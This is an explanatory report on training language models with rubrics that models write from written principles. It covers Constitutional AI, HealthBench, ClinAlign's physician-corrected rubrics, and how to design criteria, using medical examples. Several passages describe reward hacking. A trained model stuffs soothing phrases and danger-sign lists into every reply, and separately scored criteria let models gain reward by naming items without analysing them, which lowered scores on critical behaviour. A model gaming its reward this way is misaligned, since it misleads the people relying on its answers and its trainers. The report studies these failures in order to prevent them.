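# Training language models with rubrics that models write from principles, for questions without human labels

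## What rubric-based training is and which human labels it replaces

Rubric-based training is a way to improve a language model's answers to open-ended questions. Each question has a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer. A second language model reads an answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. A program turns the marks into a score, and training adjusts the first model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Experts can write the rubrics, but it is cheaper for people to write a set of general principles once and have a model use them to write a rubric for each new question. This approach suits developers who have many questions, such as patients' messages to a health service or requests for help with a contract, but no expert judgments of the answers.

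### Where the reward usually comes from

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, each answer receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters so that it produces more answers like the high-scoring ones. The algorithm works in much the same way wherever the reward comes from. Most of the difficulty is in finding a reward that reflects the quality of the answers.

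Reinforcement learning from human feedback gets its scores from people indirectly. Workers compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers then train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those marks, and use it to score the answers that nobody has time to read. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, that this method usually requires tens of thousands of human labels or more. They added that publishing the labels explains little, because nobody can read and summarize so many.

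The labels reflect the annotators' habits. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that annotators at OpenAI, when ranking replies to messages about self-harm, favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting a fault like this often requires new labels. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models also rely on superficial features such as length and formatting.

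In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answer and sets the reward. This has worked very well in mathematics, where problems have known results, and in coding, where code can be tested.

When a parent asks whether a baby's fever can wait until morning, a program cannot check the reply against a stored answer, because good replies differ in wording and emphasis, and one reply can be right about the urgency and wrong about the medicine. Preference labels would work, but doctors should give them. The same problem arises in finance. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the investment company Vanguard, describes a model that rewords users' questions before a document search. The quality of a rewording depends on regulation, the firm's own vocabulary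 and what the documents contain. Specialists can judge that quality, usually as a matter of degree, but they have little time.

### The terms, with an example

The word "rubric" comes from education, where it means a scoring guide for teachers and examiners. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models and adds that the criteria should be independent of one another and that a reader should be able to check each one separately.

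A principle is a written statement of good conduct or quality that applies to many questions, for example "Make clear how soon the person needs care and where to get it." A criterion applies to one question, and a rubric is the list of criteria for that question, often with weights. The rubric below is an invented example for a question from a parent who writes that a seven-week-old has a temperature of 38.4 °C but is feeding normally, and asks whether to wait until morning.

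| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby now | 10 |
| Explains that fever may be the only early sign of a serious infection at this age | 5 |
| Names danger signs that call for an ambulance | 3 |
| Uses calm, plain language | 2 |
| Recommends medicine at home in place of an examination | −8 |

The judge is the language model that reads the answer and marks it on each criterion. Suppose an answer sends the parent to a doctor at once, in calm and plain language, and does nothing else on the list. It earns 12 of the 20 available points, so its reward is 0.6. The last criterion has a negative weight because it describes a fault. The expert-written rubrics in *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, also use negative weights. Their weights range from −10 to 10, and one example of a fault is discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

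The principle concerns clarity about urgency. The first line of the fever rubric adds a medical fact, that a feverish seven-week-old baby needs a doctor the same night, and whoever writes the rubric has to know it. If a model writes the rubric and gets this fact wrong, answers that reassure the parent will score well, and training will make them more common.

A synthesised rubric is one written by a language model, called the rubric generator. An unlabelled question comes with no human preference, score, rubric or expert answer. The trained model is the one whose answers the judge scores and whose parameters change. A reference answer is an existing answer, by an expert or a strong model, used as a guide to what is correct. A preference pair is two answers to the same question, labelled to show which is better. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was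 meant to measure. For instance, the trained model might learn to put soothing phrases and a list of danger signs into every reply, including replies about a sprained finger.

Terms vary across papers. Many call the trained model the "policy" and the judge a "grader" or "verifier", and *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) uses "rubric" for a single criterion with its points. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the rubric, which is the standard, from the judge, which applies it. A reward model also produces a score, but its standard is inside the network, where nobody can read or edit it.

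### A ladder of human input

People can give a verdict on every question, write only a page or two of principles for all of them, or do something in between. Models have to supply the detail that people leave out.

| What people supply | What models supply |
|---|---|
| A label for every question (a preference or a score) | A reward model that extends the labels to new answers |
| An expert rubric for every question | The verdict on each criterion |
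| A reference answer for every question | The rubric, drawn from that answer, and the verdicts |
| Principles, written once | The choice of relevant principles, the criteria, the facts in them, the weights and the verdicts |

The price of a label depends mostly on who gives it. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to grade AI output, says its average rate is $86 an hour, and its advertised rates range from $10 for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*, Fortune). If a doctor at the average rate needs five minutes to compare two long answers, one label costs about $7, and 50,000 labels cost about $358,000. When the guidelines behind the labels change, some of the labeling has to be redone.

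An expert rubric takes longer to write than a preference label, but a judge can apply it to any number of later answers. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for the medical notes that an AI system drafts from recorded consultations. One rubric took 17.7 minutes and cost about $29.50, while a model-written rubric cost about two cents. Editing a model's draft is cheaper than writing a rubric by hand. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians corrected a model's drafts for 7,034 questions for $15,172.80, or about $2.16 each. A good part of the saving came from lower pay, since these physicians earned $24 an hour and the figures from Shah and colleagues imply $100. The rest came from speed, since the total covers little more than five minutes of physician time per question, including one physician's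 review and another's audit.

The available prices for reference answers are rougher. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) estimates the cost of hiring a person to solve one exam question. Tutors for the AIME, an American mathematics competition, charge $45 to $100 an hour and need about 12 minutes per problem, or $9 to $20 per problem. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a specialist answers at most two an hour. Writing a full reply to a patient is a different kind of work, so these numbers give only an order of magnitude. Developers can avoid the expense by taking reference answers from existing datasets or from a stronger model. Gunjal and colleagues used the answers already in their data and had OpenAI models turn each one into a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science.

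The human work needed to produce principles does not grow with the number of questions they are applied to. Bai and colleagues used about ten principles. Lyu and colleagues distilled 119 from their physician-edited rubrics and applied them to another 16,872 questions without asking a physician to write or edit the new rubrics. This saves a lot of work if the principles work well on the new questions, though Lyu and colleagues first had to pay experts to work on thousands of questions to get their principles.

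In a related method, Bansal and colleagues had specialists grade about 100 rewordings on a scale from 0 to 2 and explain each grade. The researchers condensed the explanations into one rubric with four weighted criteria, compared its scores with expert grades they had held back, and then had a judge apply it to every training question. The experts did no additional work as the training set grew to 79,000 questions. The experiment still used labels, because part of the reward depended on whether the search returned passages containing a known correct answer. The questions came from Natural Questions, a public general-purpose dataset that is not specific to finance.

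When humans supply only principles, models have to make every judgment specific to the question. In the fever case, the rubric generator has to identify a possible emergency, choose the relevant principles, account for what the baby's age implies, and give urgency more weight than tone. The judge then has to interpret the answer correctly. If any of these steps goes wrong, the model is trained on the resulting score as if it were correct.

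### From constitutions to rubrics

Replacing labels with written principles became prominent with Constitutional AI in 2022. Bai and colleagues took a model they had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The model criticised each reply using a principle drawn at random from a list, then rewrote the reply. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten replies. In a second stage, a model compared two replies and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these picks in place of human labels about harm when they trained the reward model.

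Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to earlier models trained on human labels about harm. The researchers still used human labels for helpfulness. They also said that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes, and that a wider group of people should redo the selection.

Mu and colleagues found principles of this kind too loose for a product, because an instruction to choose the less harmful reply leaves the model to work out what counts as harmful. Their rule-based rewards split a policy on risky requests into short statements that a grading model could mark true or false, such as whether the reply contains a brief apology or judgmental language. The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to tune the grader's instructions. Mean accuracy was about 44% for the smallest grader and 94% for the largest. The reward combined a weighted sum of the grader's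 outputs with a helpfulness score from an ordinary reward model. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback. The statements are close to a rubric, except that all requests of the same type shared them.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) relied even less on human-labelled answers. OpenAI put the relevant safety policy in a model's input and had the model write out its reasoning and a reply. It then deleted the policy text and trained on what remained, so that the model learned to recall the policy without being shown it. After that, it used reinforcement learning with a reward model that had access to the policies.

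In these early cases, the written principles could contain nearly everything the judge needed, because a company that writes a policy on refusals also decides what a correct refusal is. Medicine lacks this advantage, since no set of principles contains the correct treatment for every patient.

In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues moved to rubrics specific to each question, which they used to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On a medical test, it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with a judge that simply rated answers from 1 to 10. A single list of generic criteria for all questions did worse than the specific rubrics because it missed what each question required. The researchers also showed that the older training on checkable answers is a special case of rubric-based training, in which the only criterion is whether the answer matches the known result.

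Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat constitutions and rubrics within one scheme, where a constitution is a set of general criteria fixed before the question is seen and a rubric is the version of those criteria written for a known question. On this view, reward hacking resembles overfitting, in which the trained model adapts to one of the many rubrics that the same principles would have allowed. The scheme describes the change of scope well but explains less about where a rubric's facts come from. For example, a question about a seven-week-old doesn't include the fact that seven weeks is too young to wait, so the rubric generator has to get that fact elsewhere.

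### HealthBench

Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench as the medical test in their experiments. OpenAI released it in 2025, and much of the later work also uses it. It consists of 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria in all. A language model generated most of the conversations. The median conversation has 11 criteria, according to the comparison in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, and the judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

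Each criterion carries positive or negative points and belongs to one of five groups: accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context, and following instructions. Researchers often report results on two subsets separately. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses 34 standard criteria that several physicians validated. These criteria cover critical behaviour, such as referring an emergency. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations selected for difficulty. When it was released, the leading models scored below 32% on it.

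HealthBench adds up points, so good marks for completeness and tone can make up for a missed emergency. Its own results give this concern some support. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports a drop of a third in worst-case performance and unreliable behaviour in emergencies, even as average scores doubled within a year. ClinConsensus, by contrast, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria.

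*GAPS* (2025), which generates its rubrics from clinical guidelines, objects that the HealthBench physicians wrote and weighted their criteria without recording the evidence for them or the reasons for ranking one above another. A high score therefore shows agreement with those physicians. That agreement will often coincide with good medicine, but readers can't trace a disputed criterion back to a guideline.

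## Getting the written principles

Developers can write the principles themselves, have a model infer them from preference pairs, or have experts correct model-drafted rubrics and then condense them into general statements. The choice determines whose judgment the principles reflect and how much expert time they require.

### Principles that developers write

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, which it says it uses at various stages of training. Claude uses the constitution to produce many kinds of training data, including conversations in which the constitution matters, replies that fit its values, and rankings of possible replies. A ranking can replace a human preference label, and Anthropic traces the practice back to Constitutional AI. The announcement does not mention rubrics for single questions. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote parts of the constitution,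 gave his personal view of its uses in a talk at Yale Law School (Carlsmith, 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). Developers can put a constitution in a model's input as instructions, but Carlsmith considers it more important for creating and grading training data.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents it as a target for training and evaluation but gives few details of the training. OpenAI leaves out the training method on purpose, because it may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. OpenAI also uses different techniques for different parts of the Spec, such as safety limits, personality and the expression of uncertainty.

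The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company now groups the guidance under five values: loyalty to what people intend, avoidance of harm, honesty and openness, support for people's own choices, and care. The update also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A Chinese news report that cites Reuters, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), says OpenAI stated that its models did not yet fully reflect the new text and that it was exploring new training methods to help them do so. Another developer could borrow the text of either document, but would have to work out for itself how to turn it into rewards.

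The style of these documents affects how easily a model can turn them into criteria. Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of standalone principles. The company replaced it with long explanations because it believes a model needs to know the reasons for a rule to act well in unforeseen situations. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith accept that clear rules make violations easier to identify, but they worry about what a model learns from following them rigidly. For example, if Claude always recommends professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this does not help the person, it may learn to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the person's needs. Rubrics carry the same risk on a larger scale, because "Recommends professional help" is an easy criterion for a judge to mark and a rubric generator could add it to thousands of questions.

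OpenAI puts more weight on checkability. It wants rules precise enough that one reader can write an answer to a realistic request and another can tell whether the answer follows the rule. By this standard, "Be honest" is a good value but an incomplete rule. A rubric criterion needs much the same precision before a judge can apply it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on writing model specs.

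The main advantage of writing principles directly is that everyone knows who chose them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tobacco business plan. A company has the authority to decide how its model should handle such a request, and the public can read the decision and object to it. The method also needs no labels. Its weaknesses are that people write down only what occurs to them and that a general constitution contains little specialist knowledge. Anthropic, for instance, may give Claude separate guidelines on topics such as medical advice. A developer who wants to train a model on patients' questions needs principles from people who know medicine.

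### Principles that a model infers from preferences

People often recognise a better answer without being able to state a rule for it, so a collection of preference pairs may contain standards that nobody has written down. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe Auto-Rubric, a method for extracting these standards. They call the result a rubric, but it applies to every question, so in this report's terms it is a set of principles.

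The extraction step handles one preference pair at a time. The model Qwen3-32B reads the question and both answers, then writes criteria that explain why people preferred one of them. A judge compares the two answers using only those criteria. If it picks the answer people did not prefer, the model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, up to ten times. On HelpSteer3, an open dataset of human preferences, the judge matched the human choice for 86.1% of pairs with the early criteria and 95.8% after revision. This check shows that the criteria fit the pair they came from, but they may still be useless for other questions, for example if they reward a detail that matters only in one recipe.

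The compression step removes repetition. An embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that criteria with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program then looks for a small set of criteria with a high "coding rate":

C = ½ ln det( I + EᵀE / (nε²) )

Here E holds the vectors of the n selected criteria, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance that the researchers set to 0.5. The determinant grows with the volume that the vectors span, so criteria with different meanings raise C and near-copies do not.

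For example, if every vector has length 1, a single criterion gives C = 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises C to 1.10, while adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80. If the set already holds two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of either one lowers C from 1.10 to 1.07. The program repeatedly adds the criterion that raises C most and stops when the gain becomes negligible.

Xie and colleagues processed the pairs in batches of ten. The gain turned negative in the sixth batch, and they stopped after the seventh, having used 70 pairs, or 1.5% of the data. Finally, they grouped the remaining criteria, about 60 in all, under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, completeness, and faithfulness to the story or context.

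The researchers tested the principles on RewardBench 2, which measures how often a judge identifies the better answer. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, accuracy rose from 74.4% without the principles to 80.9% with them. A reward model built on the same network and trained on 26 million preference pairs scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues conclude that 70 pairs can replace a very large dataset, but this comparison favors their method because the count of 70 excludes the earlier training that allowed the judge to score 74.4% without any principles. A stronger reward model from the same family, built on a Llama network, scored 86.5%.

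Averaged over four tests, their inferred principles scored one to three and a half points higher than a hand-written judging prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, depending on the judge. On RewardBench 2, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, the hand-written prompt scored slightly higher, at 83.2% against 82.3%. The small overall advantage is unsurprising, since a careful editor might have listed the same five headings.

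Principles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 scored, worked almost as well as principles from human choices. One plausible reason is that the model has already learned what people generally like in an answer, and the preference pairs mostly help it write this out as principles.

Inferring principles from preferences therefore takes little effort when a suitable dataset exists, and people can read and edit the result. But the principles reflect the annotators' blind spots. If annotators reward a US hotline number in every reply about self-harm, the model may make including one a principle. Xie and colleagues also warn that principles from general conversation may miss what matters in specialised fields. In medicine, doctors would have to provide the preferences.

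### Corrected rubrics in ClinAlign

Lyu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Ant Group, collected doctors' preferences for ClinAlign in February 2026 and then had doctors correct the rubrics. They started with 103,575 questions from public preference datasets, mainly Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers. GPT-5.1 picked out the 7,034 questions (about 7%) that need clinical or biomedical knowledge to answer responsibly. Each came with a pair of answers.

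The datasets already contained users' votes, but the researchers also had three physicians judge each pair. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, and they split two to one on the rest. Three people choosing at random between two answers would all agree 25% of the time. The researchers also report a kappa of 0.47, which is moderate agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With only two options, however, 55.2% unanimity implies a kappa of about 0.40 at most, so the two figures are inconsistent unless the physicians could also declare a tie.

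The unanimity figure implies that any two physicians agreed on which answer was better about 70% of the time. Physicians agreed with the original users on only 60 to 64% of pairs, so laypeople's votes would have been a worse guide, though the gap is not enormous.

The majority vote became the label for each pair. GPT-5.1 then received the question, both answers and the label, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria covering safety, facts, uncertainty, completeness and clarity. For almost 45% of the questions, GPT-5.1 was therefore explaining a preference that one of the three physicians did not share. The finished rubric does not mark these cases, and a trained model would treat their criteria like any others.

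A physician reviewed each draft, flagged wrong items, clarified vague ones and pointed out missing checks. A second physician audited the changes. If both approved, the rubric was final. Otherwise, it went back for another round.

| Rounds needed | Rubrics | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,297 | 75.3% |
| 2 | 1,083 | 15.4% |
| 3 | 654 | 9.3% |

The average was 1.34 rounds. After approval, GPT-5.1 rewrote each rubric in a standard format, with instructions to preserve the content. Surgery and internal medicine were the largest groups among the 111 physicians who took part.

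### What 5.4 minutes per question allows

The physicians earned $15,172.80 for 632.2 hours of work, or 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per question. At $100 an hour, the same work would have cost about $9 per question.

The 5.4 minutes had to cover several people's work. Each rubric went through 1.34 rounds on average, with two physicians per round, so the project needed about 18,850 rubric readings. It is unclear whether the 632.2 hours also include the three preference labels per question, which would add 21,102 tasks.

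| Work included in the 632.2 hours | Tasks | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Review and audit | 18,850 | 2 minutes |
| Review, audit and preference labels | 39,952 | 57 seconds |

Two minutes is short for this work. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer needs about a minute to read a rubric with 13 criteria of 20 words each, and more than two minutes to read the two answers if they are 300 words each. A reviewer at the average pace could read the rubric and skim the rest. That is probably enough to catch a dangerous recommendation or a missing emergency warning in a familiar field. But the reviewer would have no time to look up a guideline or check a dose, and a surgeon reviewing a rubric about a feverish baby may need to do both.

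The high approval rate in the first round may mean that GPT-5.1 wrote good drafts, or that busy reviewers accepted text that looked reasonable, since people find it easier to approve a fluent list than to notice what it lacks. Clinicians in the experiment by Shah and colleagues took 17.7 minutes to write a rubric for a medical note. Starting from a draft explains some of the difference in time, and lighter scrutiny may explain some too. The researchers could have measured the physicians' scrutiny by planting wrong criteria in some drafts and counting how many they caught.

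Even so, the review let physicians read specific statements about specific patients' questions and strike out the false ones, which neither of the other methods allows. A preference label only records which answer is better, and someone writing a constitution has to imagine the cases.

### From 7,034 rubrics to 119 principles

A corrected rubric is useful for only one question. To reuse the physicians' work, Lyu and colleagues looked for requirements that recurred in similar situations. To define "similar", they first worked with physicians on a taxonomy with four dimensions.

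| Dimension | Categories | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Not an emergency; possible emergency, depending on missing details; emergency | 13 |
| Uncertainty | Enough information; gaps that the user could fill; gaps that only an examination or test could fill | 8 |
| User expertise | Layperson; professional | 10 |
| Task type | 21 types, such as medication safety, test results, pregnancy care and insurance | 88 |

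The question about the seven-week-old with a fever would probably count as an emergency question from a layperson, with emergency triage as the task. The missing information would probably count as the kind that only an examination could provide.

The task types came from the data. GPT-5.1 described in its own words what each user wanted, then grouped the descriptions at several levels of detail. Physicians compared the groupings, settled unclear boundaries and chose the final 21 types. They also added a type for guidance before and after surgery and other procedures, because patients often asked about this and the model's early groupings had underrepresented it.

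GPT-5.1 then assigned every corrected rubric to one or more categories. Within each category, the researchers condensed the criteria as follows:

1. An embedding model converted each criterion into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm grouped criteria with similar vectors.
3. GPT-5.1 summarised each cluster in one sentence, reducing about 60 criteria to one. Its instructions ruled out new medical requirements.
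4. The program repeated these steps up to three times. Once fewer than 100 sentences remained, GPT-5.1 reduced them to five candidates.
5. Physicians edited and merged the candidates until they agreed on the wording.

A category with 5,000 criteria would shrink to about 83 sentences after one pass and then to five. This is why every category ended up with one to five principles. With five candidates for each of the 29 categories, the physicians would have started with 145 sentences and finished with 119. Emergency triage and insurance paperwork had the same limit of five, although mistakes in triage can do far more harm.

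The principles are short pieces of practical advice. One for possible emergencies begins, "Communicate potential seriousness using calm, non-alarmist language." It then calls for ordered next steps, including when and where to seek care. Another, for insurance questions, reads, "Clearly distinguish what is legally required from common industry practice." Both are sensible, but neither contains the facts needed to decide a particular case, such as the age below which a fever needs urgent attention or what a particular insurance law says.

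Clustering makes this loss likely. Advice to state when to seek care appears in thousands of rubrics, so it survives a reduction of 60 to one. A warning that applies to very young babies may appear in only a handful, and the summary of a larger cluster can omit it. Xie and colleagues rejected clustering for a related reason, that it favours compact groups over variety. Their coding rate is more likely to keep an unusual criterion, but it would favour an odd or mistaken one just as readily. Whichever method a developer uses, somebody with medical knowledge has to check what the program discarded as well as what it kept.

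The physicians' edits matter more at this stage than in the review of single rubrics, because an error in a principle can affect every later question in its category instead of just one. For example, a principle for cases that need an examination discourages definitive statements about diagnosis and dosing. This is usually prudent, but a parent who asks for the standard dose of a common medicine may need a number. The reported 632.2 hours appear to cover only the labels and rubrics, so the time physicians spent on the principles is unknown.

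### The human labels behind the principles

Lyu and colleagues applied the principles to 16,872 questions that no physician had labelled, but the principles themselves depend on 21,102 physician judgments and on the users' votes that came with the original datasets. GPT-5.1 drafted rubrics to explain the physicians' judgments, and the principles came from 7,034 of these rubrics after they were corrected. If the physicians favoured long or cautious answers, that preference could pass through the drafts and the clusters into the rubrics for the unlabelled questions.

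The original $15,172.80 comes to about 90 cents for each new question. A model trained with these rubrics scored about as well on HealthBench as one trained with the physicians' own rubrics, but both sets of rubrics came from the same field. A developer of a legal assistant would need lawyers to do the equivalent work from the beginning. If they charged $100 an hour and worked at the same pace, 7,034 questions would cost about $63,000 before any principles were written.

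## Turning principles into a rubric for a new question

Lyu and colleagues produced rubrics for 16,872 unlabelled questions from two public collections, ChatDoctor and MedQuAD. For each question, GPT-5.1 first chose labels from the taxonomy. A program looked up the principles stored under those labels, and GPT-5.1 turned them into criteria.

### Classify, retrieve, convert

The classification prompt defines every label. GPT-5.1 picks one label each for urgency, uncertainty, user expertise and main task type, and can add secondary task types. A program then checks that the output has the right format and uses only labels on the list, but it cannot check whether those labels fit the question.

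The program then pools the principles stored under all the chosen labels, an average of 22.9 per question. If all labels were equally common, the urgency, uncertainty and expertise labels would together contribute about 12 principles, and each task type would add about four. A typical question therefore probably has two or three task types. This fits the paper's appendix, which allows two secondary tasks, better than its main text, which allows one.

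In the last step, GPT-5.1 writes 7 to 20 criteria from the question and the principles. Each criterion has to describe something that a judge can verify from the answer's text, such as "Tells the patient to stop taking both tablets" rather than "Cares about the patient's safety". Since even the longest rubric has fewer criteria than the average pool has principles, GPT-5.1 usually has to merge or drop some principles.

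The prompt includes a warning that the principles "may be incomplete or partially mismatched", so GPT-5.1 can ignore a principle that does not fit the question and add a requirement from its own medical knowledge. These additions supply facts that the principles lack, but no physician reviews them.

Lyu and colleagues gave stricter instructions to a related tool, which writes a rubric while a model is answering a user so that the model can revise its draft. The tool may not add medical requirements beyond the principles and the conversation, and it must record which principle led to which criterion. The same record would be useful in training, since a reviewer could see which principles produced no criteria.

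### An invented example

The following question and rubric are invented. A user writes that their left calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight two days ago. They ask whether they can massage it and see how it is after the weekend.

| Dimension | Label | One of the retrieved principles |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Possible emergency, depending on missing details | Explain calmly that the problem may be serious, and give ordered next steps, including when and where to seek care |
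| Uncertainty | Gaps that only an examination or test could fill | State the limits of remote advice, avoid a definite diagnosis, and name the test or clinician that could settle the matter |
| User expertise | Layperson | Follow the user's instructions and avoid digressions |
| Task type | Symptom checks (main); emergency triage and home care (secondary) | Distinguish common causes from dangerous ones |

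The first three principles are condensed versions of ones that Lyu and colleagues published, and the fourth is adapted from their definition of the task type. None of them mentions a blood clot, which is the main danger here. A clot can form in a leg during a long flight and travel to the lungs. GPT-5.1 has to know this and write it into the rubric, which might look like this:

| Criterion | Main source | Weight |
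|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to have a clinician examine the leg today | Urgency principle | 5 |
| Tells the user to call an ambulance if they become breathless or have chest pain | Urgency principle and medical knowledge | 5 |
| Names a blood clot as a possible cause | Task principle and medical knowledge | 3 |
| Explains that the user needs an examination or test to rule out a clot | Uncertainty principle | 3 |
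| Advises against massaging the leg before the examination | The user's question and medical knowledge | 3 |
| Names a less serious cause, such as a strained muscle | Task principle | 1 |
| Tells the user that it is safe to wait until after the weekend | Urgency principle | −5 |

Lyu and colleagues do not ask for weights in their published prompts. The positive weights here follow *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a rubric-generation method from the company Handshake AI. It gives 5 points to critical criteria, 3 to major ones and 1 to minor ones.

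If GPT-5.1's first draft had contained the criterion "Gives appropriate safety advice and explains the warning signs," the judge would have to decide what advice is appropriate and remember the warning signs of a clot. It might pass an answer that tells the user to see a doctor if the pain gets worse, which could leave a clot untreated all weekend. Replacing the criterion with the first two in the table fixes this because they state the action, the deadline and the symptoms. Stating the deadline also lets a doctor who reviews the rubric see if it is wrong.

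### One requirement or several

Most rubric-generation prompts require each criterion to test one thing. If one criterion required an answer to advise a same-day examination, an ambulance for chest pain and no massage, an answer that included two of the three would score the same as one that included none. The model being trained would then get no credit for improving from one to two. Developers would see rewards that stay low and barely vary between answers, or a judge that sometimes passes partly correct answers and sometimes fails them.

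A rubric generator can also split criteria too finely. If it divided the ambulance criterion into "Mentions an ambulance" and "Mentions chest pain", an answer could pass both by telling the user not to call an ambulance for chest pain. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) recommends "maximum viable atomicity", which means testing the smallest unit that is still meaningful. The paper comes from Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, and is meant for human experts, but its advice applies equally to criteria written by a model.

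*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much it can matter whether criteria are scored separately or in groups. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench's consensus criteria for critical behaviour. The model scored 54.1 before training and 26.0 after training with a judge that scored each criterion separately. When the researchers instead grouped the same, identically worded criteria and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group, the trained model scored 34.9.

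Their explanation is that separate criteria reward easy additions as readily as difficult decisions. Before any training, they edited answers to name a relevant item without analysing it. The edit raised the reward by 7.3 points when criteria were scored separately and lowered it by 0.3 when they were grouped. In the calf example, a developer could require the same-day examination and the ambulance advice together. Even with grouping, the model still finished far below its starting point. Grouping also helped little in science, where each criterion may require a whole derivation and the combined text overloaded the judge.

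### Concrete or abstract wording

Developers disagree about how specific a criterion should be. The prompt in *OpenRubrics* (2025) treats any criterion that contains a name, number or other topic-specific detail as invalid, and *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) keeps this rule. The prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) instead requires the rubric to contain every detail needed for grading and forbids abstract criteria that depend on the judge's own knowledge.

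The abstract style makes sense in OpenRubrics, where the generator compares a preferred answer with a rejected one and might otherwise turn an incidental detail of the preferred answer into a requirement. An abstract criterion also cannot contain a false medical fact. But the judge then has to supply the medical facts itself when it applies "Gives correct advice about urgency" to the swollen calf, and it is often a smaller and cheaper model than the generator. Shan and Shao cite evidence that smaller judges may need more precise rubrics.

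Tkachenko and colleagues require complete criteria because their judge sees only one criterion and the answer. Without the original question, it could not determine what "correct advice" means. Mehta and colleagues likewise put the right answer inside each factual criterion, so that the judge can compare the response with it instead of having to recall it. This seems better for medicine, because a reviewer can find and correct a false statement in a rubric more easily than an error in what the judge model has learned. But until someone corrects it, a false statement in the rubric pushes every answer to that question in the same wrong direction.

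Concrete wording can still be ambiguous. One of Mehta and colleagues' criteria for a poem was to "avoid alliteration", and the judge failed a poem for containing "his heart". They fixed the criterion by defining alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. They had found the problem by grading an answer by hand and comparing their verdict with the judge's. They then edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the judge's verdict changed too.

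A criterion may also be clear and reward the wrong thing. Tkachenko and colleagues include three tests for this in one of their generation prompts:

- Could an answer meet the criterion and still be wrong about the main question?
- Could a correct answer fail it by taking another valid route?
- Does it demand a number, name or citation that the answer could only invent?

The Wells score is a points system that doctors use to estimate the risk of a clot. The criterion "Calculates the Wells score" fails the first two tests, because one answer could calculate the score and then tell the user to wait, and another could skip it and correctly send the user to a clinician. "States the user's exact risk as a percentage" fails the third, because the user has not given enough information. A model trained on such criteria would learn to add calculations and invented figures. *Rubrics from the Task,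 Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) similarly requires that substantially different good answers be able to meet each criterion.

The criteria also have to match what the user wants. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request would reward beginner vocabulary lists. Their experts therefore restate the user's purpose in their own words before writing any criteria.

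### How many criteria

Gunjal and colleagues allowed 7 to 20 criteria per rubric, the same range as Lyu and colleagues, but their medical rubrics averaged only 7.5, so the lower limit probably had more effect than the upper one.

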